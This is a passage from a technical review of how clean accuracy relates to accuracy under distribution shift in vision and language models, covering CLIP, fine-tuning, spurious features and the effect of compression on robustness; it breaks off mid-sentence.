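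Next they took YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give effective robustness, and removed most of the language from the training. They started from a network trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

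The remaining two candidates, prompts and contrastive losses, did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise was about what would occur if the model sometimes guessed at random. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses also had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of training images was the main cause. Language helped indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

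### Which training images matter

CLIP's robustness might come from training on the test images or close matches to them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than similarly accurate models trained on ImageNet.

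However, this left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions. They used it to select 57 million photographs from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. They trained CLIP on these photographs and on other sets of the same size, and removed misplaced images from the test sets.

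| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions such as drawings in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs changed little. This held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore comes from having trained on them. But training on renditions doesn't explain CLIP's robustness to natural shifts in photographs, because the model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness to those shifts as CLIP models trained on the full mixture.

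Training on a variety of styles can also help with a style that is absent from training. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes. The extra styles therefore closed nearly half of the gap. They did not help with very crude doodles, which the models seemed to process separately from other images.

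Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on these mixtures. Variety made them more robust too, but CLIP was consistently better, possibly because its captions were more informative than labels. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' conclusion that language has almost no direct effect.

### How fine-tuning erodes effective robustness

Teams often fine-tune models like CLIP for their own tasks. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured how effective robustness changes during this process. They took networks pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but the same network kept some of it on ImageNet-R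 and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

Accuracy under shift kept rising during this decline, but more slowly than the line would predict from the rise in clean accuracy, so the network moved closer to the line. A team may therefore still prefer the fully fine-tuned model. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep high effective robustness at high clean accuracy, and none succeeded.

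The peak was higher for larger and more varied pre-training sets. This need not contradict the finding that size has no effect, which came from experiments with random subsets. Those experiments drew the training images and the clean test images from the same source, whereas here the extra images came from a different one.

Fine-tuning can do more damage when it narrows a broadly trained model. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), fine-tuning a model that had learned to reconstruct medical scans from varied data improved its results on the new dataset and worsened them on all the others. By contrast, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an image classifier on one visual style and tested it on others. Across seven fine-tuning methods, accuracy on the other styles closely tracked clean accuracy.

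Broad pre-training data isn't always the best starting point. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues adapted models to wildlife photographs and tissue slides with only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled images. On both tasks, a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels beat CLIP on clean and shifted data. The best pre-training data seems to depend on the task.

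### Two clean test sets instead of one

Studies that found CLIP unusually robust generally measured clean accuracy on ImageNet, which CLIP was not trained on. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this makes the comparison misleading.

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on which test set counts as clean. In an invented example, models A and B are trained on data from different sources. Each scores 70% on a test set from its own source and 50% on one from the other's, and both score 45% under shift. If A's test set counts as clean, B looks more robust because it reaches the same shifted accuracy from a lower clean score. If B's test set is used instead, A looks more robust.

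Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The line for the YFCC models was mostly higher when ImageNet was the clean set, but the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher when the clean set was drawn from YFCC.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean scores. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets, the prediction is

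logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

where w₁, w₂ and b come from a least-squares fit. This replaces the line with a plane, and effective robustness becomes a model's height above the plane. The table gives averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches and ObjectNet, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Models | Effective robustness, one clean set | Effective robustness, two clean sets |
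|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Adding a second predictor raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982 for the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R. Some improvement was inevitable, since a second predictor can hardly make a fit worse, but this is far more than one extra parameter would normally produce. The resulting plane also gave better predictions for most models left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. These models were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, so the plane doesn't explain all of their advantage.

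Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. That conclusion depends on what one chooses to hold constant. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set built from it probably measures partly how well a model classifies drawings. Adjusting for accuracy on that test set would remove part of the advantage CLIP gained by training on drawings. For a team that has to classify drawings, CLIP's higher accuracy is useful whether or not it counts as robustness.

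The method also requires a test set for each model's training data, and no one outside the company can build one when the company keeps the data private. Shi and colleagues add that test sets such as ImageNet-R may no longer count as shifted for models trained on much of the web.

Evidence is thinner on newer vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. *VLM Robustness*, an unfinished draft without fit statistics, covers more than 60 of these models and more than 60 image encoders on multiple-choice versions of ImageNet and its shifted variants. The vision-language models form a separate line, closer to the diagonal, and their robustness depends mainly on the image encoder. Changing the prompt or lowering the image resolution moves them along the line. But they are more robust than CLIP-style models with the same frozen encoder, and training CLIP on their instruction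 data does not close the gap. If these findings hold up, the choice of training images can't be the whole explanation.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, is more accurate than CLIP in nearly all tests on difficult natural images, and tentatively attributes this to the training data. The comparison is of accuracy under shift alone, so SigLIP2 may simply be the better model overall.

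### Loss-to-loss curves in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran a similar study on language models, using loss instead of accuracy. A language model has low loss when it assigns high probability to the text that actually follows. Validation loss is the loss on general text held out from training. For a test task, the researchers gave the model a question and measured its loss on the correct answer.

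A loss-to-loss curve plots one of these losses against the other. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and better checkpoints lie towards the bottom left. The points closely follow a shifted power law:

test loss ≈ K · (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ is the lowest loss that a model with this pretraining data could reach on the validation text, and E₂ is the lowest it could reach on the test task. K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line.

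Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one factor at a time, retrained from scratch where they could and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They also used published models, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints. The factors were:

- pretraining data, mainly FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile without copyrighted text;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into units, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 or 128,000;
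- architecture, with Llama and GPT, which are transformers, against Mamba, a state-space model that processes text without self-attention;
- model size, through both depth and width;
- context length, from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens;
- optimizer settings, including the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had small effects, and the other factors had almost none. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

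| Pretraining data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Average loss on five test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Llama | 3.32 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.78 |

Mamba and Llama differ by at most 0.16 in test loss when they share training data. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of another dataset lowers test loss by 0.6 to 0.9. More than half of that reduction comes from one task, the MMLU exam questions. Models trained on C4 do best on two of the other four tasks, so no dataset is best on every task.

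A plausible explanation is that the pretraining data determines how much a model can learn about each kind of text. Training a larger model, or training for longer, extracts more from the same mixture, which lowers both losses and moves the model along its curve. Changing the mixture changes how much the loss on one kind of text falls as the loss on the other falls. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn similar representations because they minimize the same loss on the same data, but they leave this as an open question.

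There were possible exceptions. Some published models deviated noticeably from the curves, perhaps because they use the same weights to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point to earlier work in which gradually deepening a model during training changed the accuracy it reached at a given loss.

The evidence is also less direct than the image results. The validation text and the test tasks are not a clean and a shifted version of the same task, and a good fit in loss doesn't guarantee useful accuracy. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

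### Efficient architectures and changes after training

Mamba avoids the heavy computation that self-attention requires on long texts, yet it follows nearly the same curves as the transformers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency without harming performance on other tasks. By the same reasoning, a small or fast image classifier trained on the usual data should stay on the usual line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift.

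The argument doesn't extend to changes made after training. Every factor in *LLMs on the Line* was fixed before or during pretraining, and every checkpoint got its weights by minimizing loss on the data. Post-training quantization rounds those weights, and token reduction can remove part of the input to later layers of a finished model. The modified model has the same training data as the original, but it isn't the network that training produced, and these experiments don't show that it must have the same relation between clean and shifted accuracy.

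Pruning followed by retraining is an intermediate case, because retraining can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. Distillation involves a full training run, but the student learns from a teacher's outputs, a setup that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test.

There is evidence that editing weights can change the relation. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned copy, with no further training. Shi and colleagues applied it to CLIP models pre-trained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averaged models were 4.7 points above the plane on average, compared with 2.0 points for ordinary fine-tuning. WiSE-FT was designed to improve robustness, but compression has a different aim and could move a model in either direction.

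### Comparisons within one data source

Even if data determines which line a model is on, clean accuracy can still rank the models on that line. Shi and colleagues found strong linear trends within the ImageNet models and within the YFCC models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP models with the same training regimen fell on a line, whether that regimen used photographs, renditions or a mixture. A team choosing between models with the same training data can therefore often rely on clean accuracy, at least on shifts where a line exists.

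This is a strong reply, but models trained on the same data don't always fall on the same line. The A1 recipe that Hesse and colleagues tested lost much of its accuracy on unusual images while its clean accuracy barely changed, and weight decay moved the line for wildlife photographs.

The reference line for a compressed model should be fitted to uncompressed models trained on the same kind of data. On ImageNet-R, Shi and colleagues' LAION models were on average 9.5 points above a line based on ImageNet accuracy alone. A compressed copy of such a model could lose 9 points more than its clean accuracy would predict and still be slightly above that line. The loss would be obvious in a comparison with other LAION models.

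## The case that the relation depends on the shift tested

The precise linear relations in the earlier sections were found on particular shifts. On other shifts, models with the same training data and the same clean accuracy differ widely in shifted accuracy, and on a few, models with higher clean accuracy do worse. Several groups argue that the linear relation holds only for certain shifts and that nobody should assume it for a new one. If they are right, a team that compresses a model needs to know what kind of shift the model will face before relying on clean accuracy to predict its robustness.

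### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Miller and colleagues themselves documented the best-known exception. They trained many networks and random-feature models from scratch on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumour in tissue patches. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on patches from a new hospital. Guessing would score 50%, since the task has two possible answers.

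The spread remained large after averaging each model over ten runs, so luck in a single training run doesn't explain it. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the network on heavily altered copies of its images, narrowed the spread a lot but didn't remove it.

One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set may contain far fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of each image in a small set. A repetitive test set increased the variation in accuracy under shift much more than a repetitive training set did. If the same holds for tissue slides, a network that does poorly on one hospital's stain may misclassify thousands of similar patches.

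A reference line is of little use on such a shift. If a compressed model fell 10 points below a line fitted to the Camelyon17 results, that gap would be weak evidence that compression had reduced robustness, because uncompressed models with the same clean accuracy differ by up to 45 points in accuracy under the shift.

### Noise that does not match the images

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is the other prominent exception, with an R² of only 0.44. Miller and colleagues tested their theory, which predicted this failure.

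The explanation depends on covariance, which describes how much the pixels vary and how they vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so broad patches of light and colour vary a lot from image to image, while fine detail varies little. Ordinary Gaussian noise is isotropic, meaning that it is equally strong in every direction and independent between pixels, so it is weak relative to the broad patterns and strong relative to the fine detail.

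In the Gaussian model of the line from earlier, the original data also had equal noise in every direction. Now let the inputs with label y follow N(yμ, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ can differ between directions. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

Adding isotropic noise with variance s² gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) / √(1 + s²‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ)

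The ratio ‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ depends on which features the classifier uses, so two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can have very different accuracy under noise. But if the added noise has covariance cΣ, the divisor is √(1 + c) for every classifier, so they all lie on one line.

Suppose one classifier relies on a broad pattern with variance 1 and another on a fine detail with variance 0.01, and both have 95% clean accuracy. Isotropic noise with variance 0.25 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 92.9% and the second's to 62.7%. Noise with covariance 0.25Σ lowers both to 92.9%.

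Miller and colleagues tested this on real images by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images and a similar overall strength. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, although the theory is about linear classifiers and most of the models were not linear. The theory also doesn't explain why every corruption they compared gave a more linear relation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

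In the simpler model, pruning or rounding a linear classifier almost never moved it off the line relating clean and shifted accuracy. The same formula implies that this may not hold under isotropic noise, where a change that moves weight from broad patterns to fine detail could greatly lower shifted accuracy while leaving clean accuracy intact.

### When the more accurate model does worse

A reversed relation would be worse than a loose one, because choosing the model with higher clean accuracy would tend to select the less robust model. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

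The Camelyon17 experiment started with ten networks trained on the task from different random seeds. Only the last layer of each network was then retrained, for 1 to 10 epochs and with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models. Clean accuracy varied only slightly among models built on the same network, but in nearly all of the ten groups the models with higher clean accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

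To cover a wider range, they trained another 24,000 last layers in batches of 24. The training objective for each batch was

classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

The diversity loss is high when two models in the batch respond to small changes in the same features, so minimizing it pushes the models to rely on different features. In these models, the downward trend in shifted accuracy as clean accuracy rises became obvious. Some groups also had an upward trend, which suggests that shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy up to a peak and then falls.

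Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten groups together, the points formed a vertical band with no visible trade-off. The usual practice of saving only the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy also hides it, because any checkpoints that would have done better under shift are discarded. Teney and colleagues point to a benchmark whose designers tuned every method for clean accuracy, found that all of them reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation between clean and shifted performance. A correlation would have been very hard to detect over so narrow a range of clean scores.

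The five other datasets give a mixed picture:

- On abstracts of scientific preprints, where the model predicts the subject category and the test papers come from a different period, there was a clear trade-off between clean and shifted accuracy.
- On waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with backgrounds and reverses the pairing in the test set, the trade-off was also clear.
- On online comments labelled toxic or not, the trade-off was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned a whole language model, and minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on its features.
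- On yearbook portraits from different decades, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models.
- On hospital readmissions, the relation was mostly positive throughout.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, designed so that models that rely on backgrounds perform poorly. The preprint abstracts are stronger evidence because nobody designed their shift to mislead models.

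Teney and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A small version of their theoretical regression example shows how the trade-off arises. Let the target be y = x + ε, where x is a stable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. The model can also use a spurious feature s = y + αη, where η is independent noise with variance 1. The noise scale α is 0.5 in the clean data and 3 in the shifted data.

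A model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 on both the clean and the shifted data. The best model for the clean data also uses the spurious feature s and predicts 0.2x + 0.8s. Its error is 0.2ε + 0.8αη, so its average squared error is 0.04 + 0.64α², which is 0.2 on the clean data and 5.8 on the shifted data. Adding s therefore cuts the clean error by 80% and makes the shifted error almost six times as large.

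The outcome depends on the size of the shift. In this example, s still helps as long as α stays below about 1.22. Teney and colleagues accordingly order the patterns by the size of the shift. Mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2 produce a rising line, larger shifts make more features misleading and the relation loose or reversed, and the largest shifts leave every model with low accuracy. They call this ordering informal, and it does not include a way to measure the size of a shift beforehand.

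### Label noise and reversed lines

Spurious features don't always reverse the relation. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the relation reversed only when the training data also contained wrong labels and the networks had memorized them.

Their simplest experiment on images uses Colored MNIST, a version of a well-known set of handwritten digits:

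1. Give each digit one of two labels, depending on whether it is less than 5.
2. Flip each label with probability η, the rate of label noise.
3. Colour the digits so that colour is partly tied to the label. The strength of this tie is 0.35 in one part of the training data and 0.7 in the other.
4. Train small networks, between 16 and 2,048 units wide, until they make no errors on the training data.
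5. Measure clean accuracy on the training distribution, and shifted accuracy on new digits that have no label noise and a colour tie of only 0.1.

With little label noise, networks with higher clean accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy. At higher noise rates the relation turned negative.

The networks had to fit every training label, including the incorrect ones. The shape of a digit doesn't predict a flipped label, so a network has to use something else to memorize it. Whatever it uses may then affect its predictions on new images.

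Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on satellite images with about 400 fine-tuned networks. They tied the label to the geographic region in 90% of the training images and applied label noise with a probability of 0.5. The experiments separate the three ingredients:

| Region tied to label | Label noise | Network fits every training label | Relation between clean and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
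| Yes | No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Yes | (not the variable tested) | Almost none |

The shifted images come from the same satellite benchmark on which Miller and colleagues found one of their closest linear fits between clean and shifted accuracy. So whether a linear relation appears depends on the training data and how the network fits them, as well as on the shift. Early stopping was enough to restore a positive relation here. However, the noise level is extreme, and Sanyal and colleagues present these results mainly as plots without correlation coefficients.

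They also prove a result for linear classifiers. Suppose the true label depends on a few signal features, and the shift changes only the others, which they call nuisance features. Let n be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how far the average shift pushes against those weights, and σ how much the shift varies. If no input that the classifier labels positive has a score above C, and C is at most nτγ, the shift turns such an input negative with probability at least

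1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = σ = 0.25 and C = 1, each nuisance feature lowers the score by 0.025 on average, so 40 features are enough to cancel a score of 1. The error probability is at least 63% with 50 features and at least 96% with 60. Memorizing wrong labels increases the error further because it spreads weight over more nuisance features.

In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise, more training data raised clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. They constructed the shift from the trained classifier's own weights so that it opposed every one of them, which resembles the adversary in Miller and colleagues' theory. Shifts between hospitals or cameras are rarely designed to oppose a particular model. When the simulated shift opposed the weights less directly, the relation between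 clean and shifted accuracy became positive again.

### Curved relations between groups

Some shifts change only how common each group is. A model might be trained on data in which one group supplies 90% of the examples and then used on a population in which two groups are equally common. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets with roughly this setup and found that the relation between accuracy before and after the shift was curved rather than linear.

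With these proportions, the two accuracies are simple averages:

clean accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

shifted accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

A model can therefore gain on one measure and lose on the other. Suppose a new model raises majority accuracy from 90% to 96% and lowers minority accuracy from 60% to 50%. Clean accuracy rises from 87% to 91.4%, while shifted accuracy falls from 75% to 73%. When the majority gains and the minority loses, clean accuracy rises if the minority's loss is less than nine times the majority's gain, but shifted accuracy falls if the loss is larger than the gain.

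Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy and found a narrow crescent, which they call a "moon shape". It appeared across architectures, training lengths and hyperparameters, with and without pre-training. Along parts of the crescent, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy.

The curve was most pronounced on three datasets with spurious correlations, such as one where most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. It was subtler on three others where the minority was merely rare. When Liang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation, stronger correlations produced a more curved relation.

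This is a milder departure than the scatter on Camelyon17. The relation is still precise, so a team could in principle predict from a fitted curve. But a straight line fitted to weaker models would mispredict stronger ones, and a compressed model that had only moved along the curve might appear to have left the reference line. Liang and colleagues found that methods that predict shifted accuracy from agreement between models systematically overestimate it when spurious correlations are present.

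### Benchmarks that cannot reveal shortcuts

Another criticism concerns the usefulness of the many benchmarks that do show a line. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well but still miss untreated patients, who don't yet have a tube and most need a diagnosis.

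A new test set reveals this problem only if it breaks the link between tubes and collapsed lungs. If the second hospital also takes its images after treatment, the shortcut still works, and models that use it will score well on both test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line. They conclude that such benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

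This argument about what a benchmark can test is convincing, but it gives little evidence of how often the line fails in practice. If researchers choose benchmarks because the line doesn't hold on them, clean accuracy will necessarily predict poorly there. A team whose shift resembles ImageNet-V2 can still use the line, but a good score there doesn't prove that its model has learned no shortcuts.

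### Averages that hide reversals

Clean and shifted accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an optimizer to search for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between clean and shifted accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

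On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images. On wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 over a subset of about 1,000. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was clearly negative (about −0.3 or below).

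| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
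| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Several checks suggest that the reversal isn't just a chance result of searching through thousands of images. In random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. The reversal also held for new models, though it was weaker when they came from different architecture families. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data generally didn't produce a reversal.

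The chest X-ray result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the correlation concerns average accuracy over the subset. The correlation can be reversed even if the better models do slightly better on many of the images, as long as the weaker models do much better on a smaller group. The positive correlation on the full set of chest X-rays depended on the 23% of images that the search left out.

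Wrong labels could account for part of such a core, since a more accurate model is less likely to match a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation is near zero on the images that models misclassify most often, so the method isn't simply picking out difficult or mislabelled examples. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if nearly all models fail on an image, there is little variation to correlate with anything.

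It is also hard to predict which patients belong to the reversed subset. One category of lung-lining condition applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real difference but too small to identify individual patients. AI models asked to describe what distinguished the selected images in other datasets gave inconsistent answers. Hospitals can't easily act on the failure because locating it requires testing thousands of models.

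The full-set correlations were also weaker than those behind the best-known linear fits. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of 0.74, compared with more than 0.99 for ImageNet-V2. The reversals show that average accuracy can be good while errors on particular kinds of input increase. They don't refute the claim that clean accuracy predicts average accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to within a point or two, because ImageNet-V2 was not among the datasets searched.

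Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. Their clean and shifted accuracies had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models hadn't trained on the task's clean data, or may have already seen all of the data. The result still fits the view that a reversal depends on both what a model learned from its training set and the test images.

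### How common the exceptions are

Defenders of the line can point out that it appears on shifts from real deployments, including satellite images from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras, though the fit is looser for the photographs. Miller and colleagues, who never claimed that the line holds everywhere, also cite similar trends in object detection, language processing and medical image reconstruction.

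Many of the reversals, however, come from conditions that researchers created. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise, Waterbirds uses swapped backgrounds, and OODSelect searched for the worst subset. The trade-offs that are harder to dismiss are the one Teney and colleagues found on tissue slides and the one on preprint abstracts. Even the tissue-slide trade-off isn't a fundamental limit, because methods that use extra knowledge of the task beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both clean and shifted accuracy.

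Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common inverse correlations are, and nobody else seems able to either. Researchers who study the linear relation have mostly used convenient benchmarks, and critics have mostly used benchmarks designed to be difficult, so neither set represents the shifts that occur in deployment. A positive relation is probably the more common case, but one precise enough to detect a loss of two or three points is probably much less common.

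### Telling in advance what a new shift will do

Whether a shift is natural or synthetic is a poor guide to how well clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Among synthetic shifts on CIFAR-10, the two accuracies fall close to a line under simulated fog but not under Gaussian noise. Among natural shifts, they fall close to a line on ImageNet-V2 but not on tissue slides. Yu and colleagues found that most methods for predicting shifted performance without labels work well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but that comparison averages over very different shifts of each kind.

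*OoD-Bench* (Ye et al., 2022) makes a more useful distinction, between diversity shift and correlation shift. Under a diversity shift, the new data contain features that the training data lack, such as an unfamiliar drawing style. Under a correlation shift, familiar features relate differently to the label, as when the link between colour and digit flips in Colored MNIST. Correlation shift is the more obvious threat to the relation between clean accuracy and robustness. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that a strong positive relation disappears when correlations that don't reflect causes of the label reverse or become noisy enough.

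A team can sometimes apply this without new labels by listing what accompanies each label in its training data, such as a background, a scanner or a treatment, and asking whether the same association will hold at the new site. If all of a hospital's tumour slides came from one scanner, for example, the team would have good reason to distrust the clean score. But the team can only check associations it thinks of, and on tissue slides, clean accuracy can stop predicting accuracy under a new stain even when no association has obviously reversed.

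The Gaussian theory suggests comparing the covariances of the old and new images, which also requires no labels. If the new images vary in the same directions as the old ones and in the same proportions, a linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy is more plausible. So far the direct evidence for this test comes from adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The test also can't detect whether a feature's relation to the label has changed.

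Earlier work by Mania and Sra, summarized by Teney and colleagues, predicts a linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy when each example is about as likely to occur in the new data as in the old, and when a more accurate model rarely fails on examples that a less accurate one gets right. A team can check the second condition on its clean test set. A compressed network that fixes some of the original's errors but makes many new ones would be a warning sign, even if the two had equal clean accuracy.

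Good results on another shifted test set are weaker evidence than they look. Scores on two shifted sets may rise together only because both follow clean accuracy. The partial correlation removes that common influence:

r(A, B without C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

If accuracies on two shifted test sets have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and 0.95 with clean accuracy, their partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is −0.03. A model that does better on one shift than its clean accuracy predicts would then be no more likely to do so on the other. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to corruptions correlates only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which is consistent with this pattern.

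The most dependable check is a small labelled sample from the new site. With 400 independent examples, a team can measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 4 points, which is enough to distinguish a tissue classifier that scores 60% from one that scores 90%. 400 patches cut from two or three slides would not be enough, because patches from the same slide are not independent.

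## How to tell whether an efficiency method breaks the relation

To judge whether compression made a model less robust, its accuracy losses on clean and shifted data have to be compared with the slope of the reference line. Studies of compression often conclude that a model became less robust because it lost more accuracy under shift than on clean data, but a slope above 1 already predicts a larger loss under shift. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, each point of clean accuracy comes with 1.69 points on the rebuilt test set. If compression lowers a model's clean accuracy from 95% to 94% and its accuracy on the rebuilt set from 87.9% to 86.2%, the larger loss is what the line predicts, so the model's effective robustness hasn't changed.

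Two studies can report the same accuracies and reach different conclusions about whether compression harms robustness. "Harm" may mean negative relative robustness (lower shifted accuracy than the original model's) in one study and a fall in effective robustness in the other, and only the second breaks the relation.

### The reference line and the matched model

One way to test for a break is to fit a line to uncompressed models and check whether the compressed model falls below it. The original may already lie off the line because of its training recipe, so the quantity of interest is the change in effective robustness from the original f to the compressed copy f′:

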